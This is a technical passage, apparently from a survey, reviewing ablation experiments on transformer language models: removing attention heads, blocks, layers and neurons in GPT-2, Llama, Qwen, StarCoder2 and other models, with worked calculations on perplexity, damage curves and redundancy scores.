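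GPT-2, a decoder-only model from 2019, has at least one head whose removal noticeably worsens its predictions. In *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, Ryu (2023) zeroed the 144 heads in the smallest version, which has 12 layers of 12, one at a time. Removing head (0,10), in the first layer (numbering starts at zero), raised what Ryu calls perplexity from 5.47 to 7.27. For 95% of the heads, the change was less than 0.1.

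These figures understate the damage because Ryu's formula gives the average loss in bits without exponentiating it. By the usual definition, the intact model's perplexity is $2^{5.47} \approx 44$ and the ablated model's is $2^{7.27} \approx 154$. Removing one head out of 144 therefore multiplied perplexity by about 3.5, while a change of 0.1 bits multiplies it by only 1.07.

Ryu found head (0,10) while studying the narrower question of how GPT-2 reacts when a noun and a verb do not fit together, as when a letter shatters instead of a plate. Removing this head raised the model's loss at the verb by 2.79 bits on average, whether or not the noun fitted. Removing 18 heads at random raised it by only 1.89 bits, averaged over 100 draws. If the draws came from all 144 heads, about one in eight would have included head (0,10), so a typical set without it probably raised the loss even less.

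The head's importance was hard to predict from its attention weights. Other heads were better at attending to the noun that fitted the verb, two of them in 95% of comparisons, but removing them had no comparable effect.

Ryu computed perplexity on a single text, a 41-sentence Hans Christian Andersen story, so we can't tell how much the figures would vary between texts. Ryu also used zero ablation, so the loss of a constant output may account for some of the damage.

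### Head importance in retrained models

Head (0,10) is a feature of one trained model. If a second GPT-2 were trained on the same data from different random weights, the same functions could be spread across its heads differently. Bali and colleagues examined this with 26 model designs of 2 to 12 layers, some without feed-forward blocks. They trained each design 50 times from different random weights, except the two based on GPT-2 small, which they trained 5 times.

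To measure a head's stability, they compared its attention weights with those of every head in the same layer of another copy and kept the closest match. They then averaged over the copies:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m} \max_{h'} \; \bar{s}_n(h, h')$$

Here $m$ is the copy that contains head $h$, $N$ is the number of copies, and $\bar{s}_n(h,h')$ is the cosine similarity, averaged over 100 prompts, between the attention weights of $h$ and those of head $h'$ in copy $n$. A stability of 1 means every copy has a head with the same attention pattern.

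Stability was lowest in the middle of the model. In a design with 8 layers of 8 heads, it averaged almost 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the model. If GPT-2 follows the same pattern, a retrained copy would probably have a first-layer head that attends much like head (0,10), though possibly with a different head number. Removing that head might not do as much harm, because stability compares only attention weights, not what a head copies.

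Bali and colleagues then took one copy of each design, zeroed its heads one at a time, and recorded the rise in perplexity on the same 100 prompts. Within each layer, they correlated the heads' stability with this rise. The correlation tended to fall with depth. In later layers, unlike in early ones, the less stable heads were more important to the model than their neighbours.

This trend is weak evidence. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and each is calculated from the few heads in one layer. With 8 heads, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and with 12 heads about 0.58. They also removed heads from only one copy per design, so the trend could differ between copies. A correlation within a layer compares only heads in that layer, so it does not show whether removing heads does more damage in early,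 middle or late layers.

Two copies of a model can predict text equally well but have quite different heads in the middle layers. The residual stream differed much less between copies than the heads that write to it, which suggests that different sets of heads can add up to similar totals. A layer profile averaged over random sets of heads should therefore be easier to reproduce than a list of the most important heads.

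### Idle and duplicate heads

Removing a single head often has little effect, partly because some heads are idle. Attention weights sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. If a text contains nothing for the head to copy, the head can place nearly all its weight on a position that contributes little, often the first token.

Suppose that, after multiplication by $W_V$ and $W_O$, the vector at the first token has length 0.05 and the vectors at all other positions have length 1. A head that puts a weight of 0.99 on the first token has an output no longer than 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.06, so removing it changes the residual stream very little. A head that puts only half its weight there can have an output of length up to 0.53.

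A head can also be idle while producing a large but nearly constant output. Zero ablation of such a head may damage the model's performance, but mean ablation should not. A March 2026 study reported collapsed heads, one kind of idle head, in BLOOM-1b7, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Whether a head is idle depends on the text. A head that copies names from earlier paragraphs, for example, would look useless if it were tested only on one short story without names.

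Other heads are active but have duplicates. Bali and colleagues found that attention patterns of heads within the same layer were most alike in early and late layers and most distinct in the middle. Two heads with the same pattern can still copy different information, so this is only weak evidence of duplication. Removing heads in pairs is a better test. If removing either of two heads raises the loss by 0.01 nats but removing both raises it by 0.30, each head compensates when the other is removed. Removing two idle heads would raise the loss by only about 0.02 nats.

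### Dropping a layer's whole attention block

Removing all the heads in a layer at once gets round the problem of duplicates within that layer. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, did this to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each attention block by how little it changed the residual stream:

$$\text{score}_l = 1 - \cos(X_l,\, Y_l), \qquad Y_l = X_l + \text{attention output of layer } l$$

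The cosine is 1 when the stream before and after the block points in the same direction, so a score near zero means the block changed little. They removed the blocks with the lowest scores, without retraining, and tested the remaining model on eight benchmarks. In separate experiments, they scored and removed feed-forward blocks or whole layers the same way. The table gives the average benchmark result for two models from 2023.

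| Removed | Llama-2-13B (40 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| 8 attention blocks | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| 8 feed-forward blocks | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| 8 whole layers | 60.7 | 58.6 |

Removing a fifth of Llama-2-13B's attention heads had almost no effect on its performance, while removing the same number of feed-forward blocks lowered it by 6.3 points. The comparison is not quite even, since feed-forward blocks hold most of a model's parameters. Each type of block also had its own ranking, so the experiments removed blocks from different layers. This explains how Mistral-7B could do worse without 8 feed-forward blocks than without 8 whole layers, even though whole layers include feed-forward blocks.

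Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B performed just as well with 32 of their 80 attention blocks removed. Llama-3-8B's average on four benchmarks fell only from 67.6 to 65.8 without 12 of its 32 attention blocks, but fell to 55.4 without 16. The extra loss was uneven across benchmarks. The score on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, dropped from 65.5 to 38.2, while the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, dropped from 82.2 to 71.2.

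*Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) similarly reports that Llama-2-13B lost 1.8% of its average performance when it ran without a third of its attention layers, and that removing feed-forward blocks did more harm.

The blocks with the lowest scores were mostly in the deeper layers, though not the very last ones. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) shows the same pattern in Llama-3.1-70B, whose 80 attention blocks it ranks from most to least dispensable. Of the first 40 blocks in the ranking, 39 are in the deeper half of the model. The ranking starts with layers about 75% to 83% of the way through the model and ends with the first layer.

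These rankings are not layer profiles in the strict sense, because they order the blocks by how much they change the stream and not by the damage from removing them. The two can come apart. If a block's output is at right angles to the stream and its length is a fraction $\delta$ of the stream's, then

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

An output of length 2 gets a score of 0.019 when the stream has length 10, but 0.0008 when it has length 50. If the stream grows from layer to layer, late blocks get low scores even when their outputs are as large as those of early blocks. A small change can also carry information that the prediction depends on. The benchmark results show that the selected blocks were not needed for those tasks, but they do not show that each block's importance matches its score.

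*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) describes more direct tests of what late attention contributes. In one experiment, the researchers removed all attention from a given layer upward. In some cases, though not all, this did little harm when the removal started in the top 30% of layers and much more when it started lower.

In another experiment, they left attention in place but replaced the internal states of certain tokens with states from a different prompt. When they did this in layers below roughly the top third of the model, the answer changed to match the other prompt. Above that point, the model still answered the original question, apparently because the needed information had already moved from those tokens to later positions. This supports the same conclusion without removing anything, so it does not depend on how later layers react to a missing attention block.

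### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Deleting a whole layer removes its feed-forward block along with its heads. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. They also swapped neighbouring layers, for example running layer 6 before layer 5. For each change, they used a million tokens of mixed text to measure the KL divergence from the intact model and how often the most likely next token stayed the same.

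Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model, leaving predictions spread over a great many tokens. Deleting a middle layer or swapping two neighbouring ones did little harm. Lad and colleagues report that models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, a range that evidently excludes the catastrophic cases. Swapping did less damage than deletion, so the exact order of the middle layers seems to matter less than their presence.

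Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of the Pythia models but left those of GPT-2 largely intact. Lad and colleagues also found GPT-2 more robust in general and suggest two reasons. Its developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and encourages the model to store information in more than one place. GPT-2 also has fewer parameters per layer, so deleting a layer removes fewer of them. The experiments do not show which of these differences matters.

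Pythia's design partly explains the first layer's sensitivity. Unlike in most models, the attention and feed-forward blocks in each Pythia layer process the same input in parallel. The first feed-forward block therefore receives only the current token's embedding, and Lad and colleagues regard the whole first layer as an extension of the embedding. Removing that layer gives every later layer an input unlike any that occurred in training.

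From these profiles and from other measurements, which also included Microsoft's Phi models, they propose four stages of processing:

- In the first layers, attention combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Early heads put more of their weight on the previous five tokens than later heads do.
- Up to about the middle, the model builds up features of the text but makes little progress towards predicting the next token. To check this, Lad and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, a technique known as the logit lens, and compared the result with the final prediction.
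- In the second half, many feed-forward neurons raise the probability of particular tokens. They become most numerous at a relative depth of about 85%. Because many neurons contribute to the same prediction, losing one layer does little damage.
- In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens become more common than those that raise it, and they adjust the final distribution.

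Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis with fuzzy boundaries. The deletion experiments support it only in part. They show that the model is sensitive to deleting the first and last layers but not the middle ones, which would also happen if the first and last layers made the largest changes to the residual stream. The evidence for separating the second stage from the third comes from the logit lens and the neuron counts.

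They divided the size of each layer's attention output by the size of its feed-forward output, which helps to reconcile the layer-deletion results with the attention experiments. The ratio was high in the first layers and then fell, except for a jump in the last layer of GPT-2. Most of what a late layer adds therefore comes from its feed-forward block. Deleting a whole late layer can do serious damage even if its heads are dispensable, so a profile made by deleting whole layers is weak evidence about attention in the second half of a model.

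### How the task changes the profile

In experiments on decoder-only models, deleting the first layer made performance collapse, and several results suggested that attention matters less in later layers. But most of this evidence comes from predicting ordinary text or from benchmarks with a fixed set of answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from more recent models and compared the effects across a wider range of tasks. They do not say whether a removed layer lost its feed-forward block as well as its heads.

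In Llama-3.1-8B, layer depth mattered most when the task was to look up a value in a list of keys and values. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing any later layer made almost no difference. On HellaSwag, again only the early layers mattered, and removing one lowered accuracy by up to 0.3. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, removing a layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.06, but the losses extended into the middle layers.

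The shapes of the profiles are more informative than the sizes of these losses, which are hard to compare across tasks. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test can hardly fall below the rate of guessing, so it has little room to drop on a task where the intact model already scores poorly.

Information in the prompt also changes how much damage removing each layer does. Song and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B science questions with and without a supporting text. With the text, removing almost any layer did less damage, and the reduction was greatest in the middle and later layers. A layer may therefore look more important when the model has to answer a question from memory than when the prompt for the same question contains the answer.

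The effect of removing attention layers also depends on what the model has to produce. An embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, which a search engine can compare with a query's vector. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that attention layers are more important in embedding models than in models that generate text, although later layers are still the easiest to remove. Performance fell most in models that use only the last token's vector, which could no longer separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones without enough attention. It fell less in models that average the vectors at all positions. The paper's explanation is that the last token can represent the whole passage only if attention has brought it information from all the other positions.

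### Likelihood scores and generated answers

The clearest disagreement comes from scoring the same test in different ways. Song and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU and scored the results in three ways. Two use the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers or their text, and the third lets the model write freely until it reaches an answer. With the probability-based scores, the damage came mainly from removing the earliest layers, but removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial losses when the model generated its answers.

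Part of the difference arises because a probability-based score compares only the answer options and ignores how much probability goes to other tokens. Suppose an intact model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the options A, B, C and D, and an ablation moves 90% of the probability to irrelevant tokens, leaving 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 for the options. A still ranks first, so the test counts the answer as correct. But the KL divergence from the intact model is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and if the model had to write its answer, it would most likely write something else.

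Errors can also accumulate in generated answers. If removing a layer causes a serious mistake at 1% of tokens, a single choice is still right 99% of the time, but a solution of 200 tokens has only about a 13% chance ($0.99^{200}$) of avoiding such a mistake. Each mistake also becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a damaged model degrades its own input. Perplexity on ordinary text does not capture this effect because the model always receives the correct preceding tokens.

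The following table compares the layer experiments.

| Study | What it removes | Feed-forward blocks too? | Score | Layers with the most damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | All but one head in a layer | No | BLEU; accuracy | Last encoder-decoder layer; no significant loss in BERT |
| He and colleagues | Blocks that change the stream least | Only in separate runs | Fixed-choice benchmarks | Not measured layer by layer; deeper attention mostly dispensable |
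| *Attend First, Consolidate Later* | All attention from one layer upward | No | Effect on the model's answers | Below the top 30%, in some cases |
| Lad and colleagues | One whole layer | Yes | KL divergence; most likely token | First layer, and last layer in Pythia |
| Song and colleagues | One layer | Not stated | Answer probabilities; generated answers | First layers; middle and deep layers too for generated answers |

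The attention experiments and the results on generated answers do not strictly contradict each other, because He et al. tested only on fixed-choice benchmarks. Their results do not show how well a model without half its attention blocks would write out a long solution.

Song and colleagues tested long solutions with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves step by step. In Qwen3-8B, the loss of accuracy peaked sharply at certain layers rather than changing gradually with depth. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 (counting from zero) caused especially large losses, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by more than 0.5. Layer 35, the last of the model's 36 layers, was therefore among the most important on this test. For Llama-3.1-8B, Song and colleagues say in one place that the middle and deep layers were the sensitive ones on GSM8K, and in another that the shallow and middle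 layers were.

They also removed single heads from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B. This left the feed-forward block in place, so the experiment tested attention directly. Removing certain heads lowered accuracy by about 0.6, roughly as much as removing an entire critical layer, while removing most of the others had little or no effect. Heads that share keys and values showed similar losses. This could mean they work together, but the losses would also be similar if removing one head disabled the keys and values of its whole group.

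It is surprising that removing one head in the last layer causes a loss this large, because late attention seemed to matter little on fixed-choice tests. A head in the last layer can affect only the prediction at its own position. But when the model generates text, it uses that prediction to choose the next token and then builds on that token, so a head that matters at a few decisive tokens can change the rest of the solution.

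The result did not recur in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. The largest drops in accuracy from removing one head were about 0.03 in layer 12, 0.015 in layer 18 and 0.008 in layer 30. On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, a drop of 0.008 is about 11 problems. Because each figure is the largest among a layer's 32 heads, differences that small can easily arise by chance.

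## Removing a growing share of the heads

Removing one head at a time shows how much damage each removal does while every other head still works, but not how the effects of several removals combine. To measure the combined effect, researchers remove 10% of a model's heads, then 20%, then 30%, and draw a damage curve, which plots the model's loss against the fraction of heads removed.

Let $\Delta_h$ be the rise in loss from removing head $h$ alone, and $\Delta(S)$ the rise from removing all the heads in a set $S$ together. If the effects simply add up, a random set with a fraction $f$ of the model's heads does an average damage of

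$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(S)] = f \sum_{h} \Delta_h$$

which is a straight line. If the curve for random sets bends upward away from this line, heads do more damage together than their single removals predict.

### How the order of removal shapes the curve

Many experimenters rank the heads by importance before removing them, and this ordering alone can make the curve bend. Suppose a model has ten heads, that removing each one alone causes damage of 0.20, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 nats, and that these effects add up exactly. The table gives the total damage for three orders of removal.

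| Order of removal | 20% of heads | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least important first | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Random (average) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| From both ends of the ranking | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Removing the least important heads first produces a curve that starts flat and ends steep, even if the heads do not interact. The same shape after removing heads at random, or from both ends, is evidence that they do interact.

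Duplicate heads are one possible cause. Suppose any one of four heads can perform a given function, so the function fails only when all four are removed. Removing a random half of the model's heads then destroys about $0.5^4$, or 6%, of such functions, and removing 80% destroys about 41%. If each function had only one head, the figures would be 50% and 80%.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a simplified theoretical model. When the data had $F$ hidden features and the model had $H$ heads, a greedy procedure could remove about $H - F$ heads without a significant loss, leaving roughly one head per feature. With 12 heads and 4 features, that is 8 heads, or 67%. The heads specialised in this way with two modified softmax functions that let irrelevant heads lower their attention scores. A language model may have no fixed number of features in this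 sense, so the result is only a possible explanation for the curves measured in practice.

### The gradient importance score

Ranking heads by single removal takes one run per head, and the largest GPT-2 model has 1,200. Michel and colleagues used a cheaper score based on the mask variable $\xi_h$ (1 for an active head, 0 for a masked one):

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|a_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial a_h(x)}\right|$$

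Here $a_h(x)$ is the head's output on text $x$. The derivative measures how fast the loss changes as the mask variable moves away from 1. Extending that slope all the way to 0 gives an estimate of the damage from removing the head:

$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 1) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}$$

The absolute value keeps effects on different texts from canceling out. If removing a head would raise the loss by 0.3 nats on one text and lower it by 0.3 nats on another, the plain average would be zero, but the score would be 0.3. A forward and a backward pass over the data give the scores of all heads.

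The estimate can fail when the loss does not change linearly. If two heads supply the same information and one is enough, a small change to either may hardly affect the loss. Both heads then get low scores, and a pruning procedure may discard both early.

Michel and colleagues also divided the scores in each layer by their $\ell_2$ norm, which removes information about how the scores' overall size varies with depth. Raw scores of 4, 2, 2 and 1 in one layer become 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and so do raw scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 in another. Pruning by the normalised score would therefore treat the two layers alike, even if the heads in one matter ten times as much.

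### Progressive pruning in translation models and BERT

Michel and colleagues removed 10% of each model's heads at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring heads and without retraining. Removing about 20% of the English-French model's 288 heads or about 40% of BERT's 144, roughly 58 heads in each case, had no noticeable effect. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

The tolerable share depended on the task. BERT could lose up to 60% of its heads when trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and about 50% when trained to judge grammatical acceptability or detect paraphrases. The share also depended on the type of attention. Removing more than 60% of the translation model's encoder-decoder heads ruined its output, but with only 20% of the heads left in either kind of self-attention, it still scored around 30 BLEU, compared with 36 when intact.

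Surprisingly, the gradient score gave a better pruning order than the measured effects of removing each head. One likely reason is that the measured effects were noisy, since only 8 of the 96 encoder heads had shown a significant effect.

The least important heads were removed first, so the flat start of these curves is weak evidence that heads can compensate for one another. Michel and colleagues got more informative results by pruning a smaller German-English model, with 6 layers of 8 heads, after each pass through its training data. After each of the first two passes, the BLEU score fell linearly as they removed more heads, which, with this order of removal, suggests that all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onward, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original score. The differences between important and unimportant heads had therefore developed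 during training.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training itself decide which heads to remove. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate $g_h$ and added a penalty for open gates to the usual translation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

Voita and colleagues made the gates random and penalised the probability that each one is open, which changes smoothly. They did this because the number of open gates (an $L_0$ penalty) changes in jumps, so penalising it directly would give training no gradient. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates.

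In an English-Russian model, this removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads, or 79%, and lowered BLEU by only 0.15. The last heads to be removed had specialised roles, such as attending to neighbouring words, syntactically related words or rare words.

Michel and colleagues' model lost about 6 BLEU when they removed a similar share of its self-attention heads. The two models translate different language pairs, but retraining plausibly explains most of the gap, because the rest of the network can adapt while the gates close. Voita and colleagues' result shows how few heads a model can be trained to work with, not how much a finished model's performance drops when heads are removed.

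### Damage curves for four sizes of GPT-2

BLEU and accuracy can miss damage that does not change the final answer. In *Too Big to Fail*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) instead measured log perplexity in the four sizes of GPT-2. They were looking for an analogue of cognitive reserve, the hypothesis that some people's brains can absorb more damage than others before symptoms of dementia appear.

To rank the heads, Li and colleagues trained each model further on 108 spoken descriptions of the "Cookie Theft" picture, a kitchen scene used in neurological tests. Half the speakers had dementia. Heads with larger gradients during this training ranked as more important. They then masked heads in the original models from both ends of the ranking, so masking 20% meant removing the top 10% and the bottom 10%. They reasoned that the top heads carry the content of the description and that the bottom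 heads might carry subtler features of language. They measured log perplexity on descriptions of the same picture by healthy people from a separate study.

| | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 355 million | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
| Attention heads | 144 | 384 | 720 | 1,200 |
| Fit of a straight line ($r^2$) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Fit of an exponential curve ($r^2$) | Did not converge | Did not converge | 0.97 | 0.99 |

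In the small model, log perplexity rose almost linearly with the share of heads masked. In the larger models, it stayed relatively flat until 40% to 50% of the heads were masked, then rose steeply. The curve for XL differed significantly from those for the small and medium models.

Log perplexity is the average loss. If it rises linearly with the fraction $f$ of heads removed, as $a + bf$, then perplexity grows exponentially, as $e^{a}e^{bf}$. A rise of 0.1 nats for every 10% of heads removed would multiply perplexity by about 1.1 at each step and by about 2.7 over the whole range. In the large and XL models, log perplexity itself grew exponentially, so perplexity grew faster than exponentially.

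The XL curve was flat and then steep, which is good evidence that the model's heads interact. If the ranking was accurate and the damage from each head added up, masking from both ends would have done the most harm at the start. If the ranking was uninformative, the masked sets would have been effectively random and the curve should have been straight.

For comparison, Li and colleagues zeroed a growing share of the columns in the embedding table. Each column holds one coordinate of every token's vector, so zeroing columns degrades the input to all layers, much as corrupted text does. In all four models, log perplexity hardly changed until 40% to 50% of the columns were zeroed, then rose sharply. The results did not differ significantly between model sizes, and they conclude that the reserve of larger models lies in attention.

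This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because finding no significant difference between four curves does not show that they are the same. Also, GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so zeroing the table's columns may have damaged the output as well as the input.

Using a method from their group's earlier GPT-D study, Li and colleagues also looked for the share of heads to mask so that comparing the damaged model with its intact copy best separated speakers with dementia from healthy ones. The best shares were 9%, 24%, 54% and 90%, from the smallest model to the largest. These figures are less reliable than the perplexity curves. Li and colleagues chose each share on the same 48 transcripts they used to report accuracy, which was 81% to 83% in every model. Each transcript accounts for about two percentage points of accuracy, and accuracy fluctuated after its peak, so a few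 transcripts could change the best share considerably.

### Importance mixed with depth

A curve for the whole model does not show which layers cause the damage, because a global ranking mixes importance with depth. Li and colleagues list the rank of every head in GPT-2 small, from 0 to 143. The average rank is 37 in the first layer and 91 in the eleventh, whereas each layer's average would be near 71.5 if rank had nothing to do with depth.

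The first 12 heads masked in this model also came from different depths. The six from the low-numbered end of the ranking included three in the first layer and one in the second. The six from the other end were all in the fifth to tenth layers. Each step along the curve therefore changes both how many heads are masked and which layers they come from.

Rank 0 is head (0,10), the first-layer head whose removal multiplied perplexity by about 3.5 in Ryu's experiment. Masking from both ends removes this head at the start, so the small model may have looked fragile partly because it lost one unusually important head. But a jump as large as Ryu's would be hard to reconcile with such a straight curve, so the head may matter less on these transcripts. Repeating the experiment with head (0,10) always active would show whether its removal contributed to the apparent fragility.

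To study depth, an experimenter can remove 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each layer's heads at random and plot a separate curve for each layer. Roll and colleagues follow a similar plan, but they make graded lesions to weights instead of heads.

### Ranked and random heads in a code model

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) removed up to 800 heads from StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. The 3-, 7- and 15-billion-parameter versions have 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads. The models had to predict a missing token in a Java file.

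To rank the heads, they trained a classifier to predict from the heads' attention patterns whether the model's answer would be correct. They then scored each head using SHAP values, which divide a classifier's prediction into contributions from its inputs. They zeroed growing sets of heads with the highest values, the lowest values or values near zero, as well as random sets of the same size. Each test used 1,000 answers that the intact model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong.

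Zeroing a few heads with either the highest or the lowest values increased the number of correct answers, by up to 271 when the 15-billion-parameter model predicted line endings. Zeroing more of these heads made performance collapse until every answer was wrong. Zeroing random heads or those with values near zero caused only a gradual decline.

The share of heads removed at the point of collapse varied with the task:

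| Task | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a text string | 100–200 heads (14–28%) | About 200 heads (17%) |
| Predicting a line ending | 200–400 heads (28–56%) | About 400 heads (35%) |

Unlike GPT-2, StarCoder2 shows no clear sign here that a larger model tolerates losing a larger share of its heads.

The gains may be smaller in ordinary use, because half of the test answers were wrong by design. If an ablation corrects 35% of wrong answers and makes 8% of right ones wrong, accuracy on the balanced test rises by 13.5 percentage points. For a model that is normally right 80% of the time, accuracy would rise by only 0.6 points, since $0.2 \times 0.35 - 0.8 \times 0.08 = 0.006$.

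Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits in the model compete to produce an answer. Removing a few heads could end this competition, and the collapse could come when the last working circuit breaks. They say this needs more research. The random sets show that the number of missing heads alone does not explain the collapse, but Katzy and colleagues matched these sets only by number of heads, not by layer. If heads with extreme values cluster in a few layers, removing them could disable attention in those layers, while random removal would spread the damage across more layers.

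### Masking attention neurons

Removing single coordinates of the attention computation instead of whole heads gives a finer damage curve. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) masked 10, 100 and 1,000 of these coordinates, or attention neurons, in three models. To rank the neurons by sensitivity to a degraded input, they added random noise to the input embeddings 100 times and measured how much each neuron's activation changed on average. The table gives perplexity on encyclopedia text, with standard deviations over 100 random sets.

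| Model | Intact | 1,000 random neurons masked | 1,000 most noise-sensitive neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 18.2 | 28.3 ± 14.8 | 109.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.9 | 28.2 ± 10.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.5 | 14.1 ± 0.2 | 14.8 |

Qin and colleagues call these increases mild, which is fair for the three-billion-parameter Llama model, but Qwen's perplexity rose sixfold. Model size may explain part of the difference. If an attention neuron is one coordinate of a head's output, 1,000 neurons are about 4.7% of the total in the Qwen model, 3.1% in the smaller Llama model and 1.2% in the larger one. A curve plotted against the number of neurons would therefore make the smallest model look more fragile even if all three tolerated losing the same share.

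In the one-billion-parameter Llama model, masking the most noise-sensitive neurons did no more damage than masking random ones, so a component can respond strongly to a degraded input without being especially important to the prediction.

Masking attention neurons did little damage compared with masking a few feed-forward neurons. Masking four neurons in the matrix that projects a feed-forward block's result back to the residual stream raised the same Llama model's perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.6 million.

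### A redundancy score

Qin and colleagues masked these four neurons in every combination, which makes it possible to calculate how much of the damage comes from losing them together. A simple redundancy score divides the joint damage by the sum of the single damages:

$$R(S) = \frac{\Delta(S)}{\sum_{h \in S} \Delta_h}$$

A score of 1 means that the damage from removing the heads together equals the sum of the damages from removing each alone. The duplicate heads in the earlier example have a score of 15, because removing either one does 0.01 nats of damage but removing both does 0.30. A score below 1 means the damages overlap, as when one head uses the output of another. If removing either head does 0.20 nats of damage and removing both also does 0.20, the score is 0.5.

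Masking Qin and colleagues' neurons 0 to 3 one at a time causes damage of 0.031, 0.021, 0.027 and 0.011 nats, respectively. Damage is the natural log of the ratio of masked to intact perplexity, which for neuron 0 is ln(18.48/17.92) = 0.031.

| Neurons masked together | Perplexity | Joint damage (nats) | Sum of single damages (nats) | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 19.6 | 0.088 | 0.052 | 1.7 |
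| 0, 1 and 2 | 24.9 | 0.327 | 0.080 | 4.1 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 11.39 | 0.091 | 126 |

The score rises slowly over the first three neurons, then jumps with the fourth. The score for all four would be about 960,000 if it were calculated from differences in perplexity instead of loss, because perplexity exaggerates large losses. Qin and colleagues found these neurons by searching for a small set whose joint removal would multiply perplexity at least tenfold, so a typical set would score much lower.

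A high score does not prove that components are duplicates. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model's perplexity is 1.6 million, so it is putting high probability on wrong tokens. Losing a shared function might leave the model uncertain, but confident errors suggest that removing the neurons also pushed later computations into an abnormal state.

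Michel and colleagues' translation results allow a rough calculation of the redundancy score for attention heads, which is the joint loss divided by the sum of the single losses. Removing the 16 heads in the first encoder layer one at a time changed BLEU by a total of −0.40, while removing all but the best head lowered it by 1.31. Whichever head they kept, the single losses of the other 15 add up to at most 0.51, so the redundancy score is at least 2.6. In the sixth encoder layer, the single removals add up to a gain, while removing 15 heads together lowered BLEU by 0.36, so the redundancy score is negative and has no useful meaning. It is safest to report the joint loss and the sum of single losses alongside the ratio, especially when most single effects are close to zero.

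*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites newer work in which researchers learned a gate for each head and found that a head's effect can depend on the context and on interactions with other heads. A redundancy score therefore applies only to the text it was measured on. It also does not show where the interaction happens. Heads in the same layer work independently, so if removing them together does more damage than the sum of removing each one alone, the extra damage must arise in the computations that follow.

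## How later layers respond to damage in earlier ones

The layers above an ablation receive upstream damage, and they can make up for part of the loss or add to it.

### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect on the correct token $y$ is its own term in the sum that makes up the token's logit:

$$\text{DE}_c = \frac{c_{\text{out}} \cdot w_y}{S}$$

Here $c_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that component $c$ adds to the residual stream at the last position, $w_y$ is the unembedding matrix's column for $y$, and $S$ is the factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream. Experimenters keep $S$ at its value in the intact model. They also subtract the average of all the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

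The total effect is the fall in the logit when the experimenter ablates the component and lets every later component respond:

$$\text{TE}_c = \text{logit}_y^{\text{intact}} - \text{logit}_y^{\text{ablated}}$$

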